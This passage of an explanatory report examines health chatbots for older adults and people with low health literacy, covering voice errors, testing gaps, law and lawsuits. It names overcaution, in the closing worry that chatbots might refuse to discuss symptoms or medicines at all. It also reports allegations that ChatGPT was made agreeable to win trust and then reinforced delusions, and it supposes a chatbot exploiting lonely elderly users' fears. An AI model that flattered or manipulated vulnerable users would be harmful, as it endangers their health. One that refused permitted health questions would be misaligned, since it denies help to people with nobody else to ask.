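Family help can also reduce people's privacy and independence. The retired nurse may not want her son to know that she has asked about incontinence or depression. If the chatbot alerted him automatically, she might stop asking. It would be better to let her choose whom to involve and on which subjects, and change her mind later. Some people have no relative they can ask, or depend on one who controls their money or treats them badly, so family help can't be the only safeguard.

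### When the answer is spoken

Spoken answers help people who see poorly or struggle to read, but a listener can't glance at a link or look back at a warning. They also can't tell just from hearing the name of a hospital or health service whether its website supports the advice.

Speech recognition is another weak point. *The Role of Multimodal Generative AI in Older Adults' Health Management* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of generative AI with people aged 60 and over. Eight used voice, and inaccurate speech recognition was a persistent problem in the field. With medicines, a misheard word can be dangerous. For example, a voice assistant might confuse Celebrex, a painkiller, with Celexa, an antidepressant. The assistant could repeat the name, say what the drug is for and ask the user to confirm both.

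The chatbot could also give one instruction at a time, then send a large-print copy with its sources to the user's phone or, with permission, to a pharmacist. The answer would take longer, but the listener would have less to remember.

Teach-back suits spoken conversation. One trial in the review by Talevski and colleagues tested it with 637 callers to an Australian telephone health service. Callers who received it seemed more confident about what to do next, but the difference could have been due to chance. They were about 31 on average and spoke to people, so an older person talking to a chatbot might respond differently.

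### Testing with the people who need it

Developers can't tell whether these safeguards work for older adults or people with low health literacy unless they test them with both groups. Liu and colleagues reviewed 28 studies, which mostly involved older people with normal cognition and few health risks. Only five discussed or assessed how bias or errors in the AI might have affected the results.

Small tests can easily miss rare problems. The main Google experiment had only eight participants known to be over 60. If 5% of older users would dangerously misunderstand an answer, a test with eight older users has only a 34% chance of including even one such person. A 95% chance requires about 60. Properly testing older adults, people with low health literacy, and people in both groups would take several times that number, and developers would have to recruit many of them through clinics and adult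 reading classes instead of online panels.

Some researchers measure health literacy but recruit from the wrong places. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025), people playing patients took the short TOFHLA health literacy test, learned about a hospital discharge note from a chatbot or a person, and then took a comprehension test. The design is good, but the participants came from a university.

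Others use simulated patients. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests chatbots that explain discharge instructions. Its simulated patients with low health literacy misread dosing intervals and say "yes, I understand" when they are confused, which could expose a chatbot that accepts that answer as proof. But because the researchers wrote these habits into the simulation, it can't reveal difficulties they didn't think of. In the Oxford trial, simulated users did far better than real ones.

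Developers now publish some relevant information. Google's researchers reported their participants' ages, education and confidence with medical forms, which show that few were older or had trouble with forms. The evidence for the improvements OpenAI announced in June 2026 came from physicians' ratings and automatic checks, which don't show what a patient with weak reading skills would understand or do. Separate results for people over 75 and for people with low scores on a performance test of health literacy would be more informative, especially if they included how many followed a planted error.

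### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It could cover a chatbot that exploits the fears of lonely 80-year-olds to make them replace their heart tablets with a supplement.

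The ban probably doesn't cover an ordinary mistake. A chatbot that gives everyone the same bad advice about asthma isn't exploiting anybody's age, even if older people are more likely to die from following it. Low health literacy isn't on the ban's list, though it may overlap with disability or poverty. The ban also doesn't require a chatbot to ask about other medicines, write plainly or refer anyone to a pharmacist.

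California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to use titles or wording that falsely imply that an AI system has a health care licence. An earlier California law, AB 3030, requires clinics to tell patients when AI wrote a clinical message and how to reach a human. In audio messages, the notice must be spoken at the start and the end. Clinics are exempt if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, which gives them a reason to pay for review. But AB 3030 doesn't apply when somebody asks a general-purpose chatbot a question at home, and a chatbot that complies with AB 489 can still give a wrong dose.

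Lawsuits could target the advice that chatbots give. In October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by, among other things, reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states rely on consumer protection laws. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

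OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for all AI companies. The protections it listed were parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections. Parental controls are for families with children, and an 80-year-old would not learn from any of the three that her painkiller is dangerous with warfarin.

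The private suit by Scott Winters, the former pastor from Florida, goes further by accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. If courts accept OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, the responsibility for catching errors will stay largely with users. If they reject it, developers will have a stronger reason to add questions and human review, but developers might also protect themselves by refusing to discuss symptoms or medicines at all. That would prevent some bad advice but also deny help to people who have nobody else to ask.
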